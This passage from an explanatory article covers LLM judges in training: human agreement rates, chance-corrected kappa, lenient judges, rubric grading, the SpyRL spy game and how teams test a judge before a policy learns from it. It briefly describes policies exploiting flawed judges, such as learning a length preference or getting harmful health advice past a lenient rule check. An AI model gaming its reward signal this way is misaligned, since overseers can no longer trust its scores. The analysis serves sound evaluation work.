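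When self-reward doesn't track quality, there may be no lasting gain, as in Wang's mathematics experiment with an equal-size judge.

### Where judges agree with people

Human opinion is the usual standard for open-ended tasks, but people disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons on MT-Bench's chat questions, leaving out ties, while people agreed with each other on 81%.

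The rate at which humans agree with each other is only an approximate ceiling on how often a judge can agree with them. If two people each pick the better answer 89% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on about 80% of pairs, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them 89% of the time.

Agreement figures also depend on what counts as agreement. The 71.0% that Soumik reported for the best judge on MT-Bench isn't directly comparable, because a tie was one of the possible labels, which makes matching harder. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

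κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Soumik's best judge had a κ of 0.549, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a judge is lenient. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models on feedback about 366 faulty programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Suppose a judge has rates of exactly 96% and 25%, and 90% of the feedback is correct. The judge agrees with the true labels 89% of the time, slightly below the 90% it would reach by approving everything, and its κ is only 0.25.

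Verdicts on technical content are therefore not automatically more reliable than verdicts on matters of taste. Whether a program or a sum contains an error has a definite answer, but the judge still has to work it out.

In creative writing, an LLM judge and human readers have reached similar overall conclusions. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared stories by Qwen3-4B before and after training. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's stories 81.3% of the time on one set of prompts and 75.1% on another. Ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 200 prompts from each set and preferred the trained model's stories 80.0% and 85.0% of the time, respectively.

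That is good evidence about which model wrote better stories, but weaker evidence that single verdicts are correct. If two evaluators each favour the same model in 80% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons, they would agree on only 68% of pairs. The trained model was also clearly better, whereas two outputs from one policy are usually close in quality. A judge's published accuracy therefore probably overstates its accuracy in self-comparison.

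### Giving the judge more information than the writer

Designers can give the judge an advantage over the writer by showing it something the writer can't see. Behavioral Self-Rewarding gives the judge a reference solution, and Moonshot AI keeps Kimi K2's judging tied to checkable tasks. Tools can also provide this advantage. In Feng and colleagues' system, a program recalculated a report's figures from the original data, so a false number would fail even in fluent prose.

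When no reference solution exists, another option is to grade with a rubric drawn from a source text, as Huang and colleagues do. The table shows the benchmark scores for Qwen2.5-7B. A larger model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the grading.

| Training | Health questions | Creative writing | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 42.3 | 12.3 |
| More pretraining on the source texts | 27.5 | 41.4 | 14.0 |
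| Imitating answers written with the text in view | 25.9 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| Preferences based on the rubrics | 29.6 | 44.3 | 16.2 |

The middle rows show that exposure to the texts doesn't explain the whole gain. For health questions, the benefit may well come from facts in the medical articles. But the creative-writing texts were book summaries, which don't contain information about which of two stories is better, and the gain there was still two points. So some of the improvement probably comes from the ordinary gap between writing and judging, or from training only on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The version already trained to follow instructions improved less on health questions, from 40.4 to 41.1.

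A rubric helps only if the judge applies it. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found that judges' overall verdicts often don't follow from their own scores on the rubric's criteria. For one judge, those scores explained less than 10% of the variation in its verdicts.

Judges can also miss violations when a rubric is long. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a response that told a user to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting they consult a doctor. The judge found a violation when it was given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when that rule was part of a long set. Every judge they tested became less consistent as the set grew, almost always by becoming more lenient. Asking for structured reasoning didn't reliably help, but clearer rules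 and further training did.

For a policy that writes health advice, this leniency is worse than random noise, because it would let the same kinds of harmful answer through every time. A simple precaution is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time and have a program combine the results. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends separate evaluators for separate criteria. The aim is to stop polished writing from raising the score for accuracy.

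### A substitute task with a known answer

Some open-ended tasks can be turned into a game that has a right answer. SpyRL, the method that Wang and colleagues used to train their story writer, is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. For summaries, it works like this:

1. A program picks one of five players at random as the spy.
2. The other four players receive a complete government report. The spy receives the same report with a continuous 20% of it masked.
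3. Each player writes a summary.
4. Each player reads all five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
5. The program rewards correct votes, and it rewards the writers according to how few votes they received.

The program chose the spy, so it can check every vote without a human label or an outside judge. Training alternates between improving the writing and the detection.

If the spy receives *m*ₛ votes, writer *j* receives *m*ⱼ, and the four fully informed writers receive *m̄* on average, the writing rewards are:

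*R*(spy) = −β(*m*ₛ − *m̄*)

*R*(*j*) = (β/4)(*m*ₛ − *m̄*) − λ(*m*ⱼ − *m̄*)

The constants β and λ set the strength of the two terms. Suppose that both are 1, and that the spy gets three votes and one informed writer gets two. The four informed writers average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5, the informed writer with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three get 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero.

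Only the votes can be checked against a known answer. The writers' rewards depend on the voters' opinions, and no hidden label shows which of the four informed writers did best. The method therefore works only if voters tend to suspect the worse outputs. In 100 games for each of two tasks, summaries and stories, the outputs that received more votes also got worse average rankings from GPT-4o.

The results are strong for a method without an outside judge. Qwen3-4B's summaries of government reports overlapped more with human-written ones, raising the ROUGE-L score from 30.2 to 36.7. A version of the game in which players write and solve mathematics problems raised accuracy on MATH500 from 68.2% to 79.5%, a gain that an LLM judge's preferences can't explain. On one set of prompts, the students preferred the trained model's stories more often for novelty (80.0%) than for consistency (64.5%),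 even though the voters might be expected to penalize unusual stories because an odd detail can look like a guess.

Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with training on rubric scores from an outside judge. Against a model trained on Qwen3.5-27B's scores, SpyRL's stories won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons, depending on the prompts. Against one trained on GPT-4o's scores, they won 48.9% and 48.2%, so SpyRL roughly matched training with a much larger judge and saved about $900 in judging costs. GPT-4o also judged the pairwise comparisons, which may have favored the model trained on its scores.

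The choice of game matters a great deal. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model trained on one task to the untrained model when both were tested on another.

| Trained on | Tested on summaries | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 51.8–56.1% | – |
| Summaries | – | 59.1% |
| Mathematics | 41.7–45.6% | 40.9% |

Training on the mathematics game made the model worse at both kinds of writing. The game also can't correct a mistake that all the players share, because a false claim that appears in all five summaries doesn't help the voters tell which writer had the masked report.

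### Testing a judge on one task

General results can't establish whether a particular judge is good enough for a particular policy, so a team has to test that combination. One example is a policy that writes research reports and will learn from its own verdicts.

The team should begin with pairs of reports from that policy, sampled the way training will sample them. At least two experts should compare each pair independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and may declare a tie. How often the experts agree shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. If they rarely agree, the criteria are too vague, and training on them would mostly teach the policy the judge's own preferences.

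Google's guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for checking a judge. That is enough to identify a very poor judge, but if the judge agrees with human raters 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 pairs and 4.5 with 400. Self-comparison needs the larger number because it involves many close pairs. A team that uses some of these labels to refine the judge's prompt should test the prompt on other pairs, since it may work only on the examples used to refine it.

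The judge then compares every pair in both orders to reveal position bias, and repeats some comparisons in the same order. According to Lagonsin's description of Google's guidance, large swings between identical runs suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. The guidance also recommends measuring the judge's agreement with experts, corrected for chance, which would expose the lenient judge in the earlier example.

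Disagreements between the judge and the experts deserve more attention than the overall agreement rate. To test for a preference for length, the team can compare how often the judge and the experts chose the longer report. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 200 pairs, and the experts chose the longer report in 100 of the 200. A judge whose errors were random would also choose it about 100 times. If the judge instead chose it 130 times, it picked the longer report in 45 of the 60 disagreements and the shorter one in 15. A split this uneven would very rarely happen by chance. An equally accurate judge whose errors split 30 to 30 would be much safer to train on.

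Human-labeled data may contain few examples of a rare but serious fault, so the team should also create some. It can copy a good report and change a figure, invent a citation, delete an important caveat or add a page of padding. The judge should prefer the original each time. The change is easy to spot when the two reports are nearly identical, so the team should also have the judge compare the damaged copy with a different good report.

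*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes a working version of this test at MagicSchool, which provides AI tools to millions of teachers. At first, only 0.6% of its LLM judges' flags were correct. The team softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each of the 21 judges, and flagged an output only if its judge failed it on every repeated run. Precision rose to 49%, and all 21 judges still caught every example in a synthetic set of egregious failures. Without that set, the team couldn't have known whether the judges had become more accurate or just more lenient. But egregious failures are easy to catch, and a policy in training is more likely to produce subtle ones.

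A different model should serve as an outside judge, and its verdicts should never affect the rewards, the prompts or the choice of training pairs. Its independence matters more than its size. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all make the same errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) therefore recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. In AICET's experiments, a statistical correction based on a small amount of human-labelled data estimated quality more accurately than any of the voting methods.

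These results describe the policy at one moment, so the team has to repeat the tests on new outputs. Netflix does this for a judge that screens AI-written explanations of its recommendations. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), people rescore about 300 explanations a week, Netflix recalibrates the judge if it drifts, and a person must approve any change to the rubric. Netflix has not published figures for the effect on viewing.

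A training run can change a policy much faster than that. In Wang's experiment with an equal-size judge, accuracy had risen slightly by step 40 and fallen far below its starting point by step 150. The schedule should therefore be based on training steps instead of dates, and the team should collect new expert labels whenever the outside judge stops confirming the gains. If the experts no longer prefer the newer reports, the team should return to the last version the experts preferred and fix the judge before resuming training.
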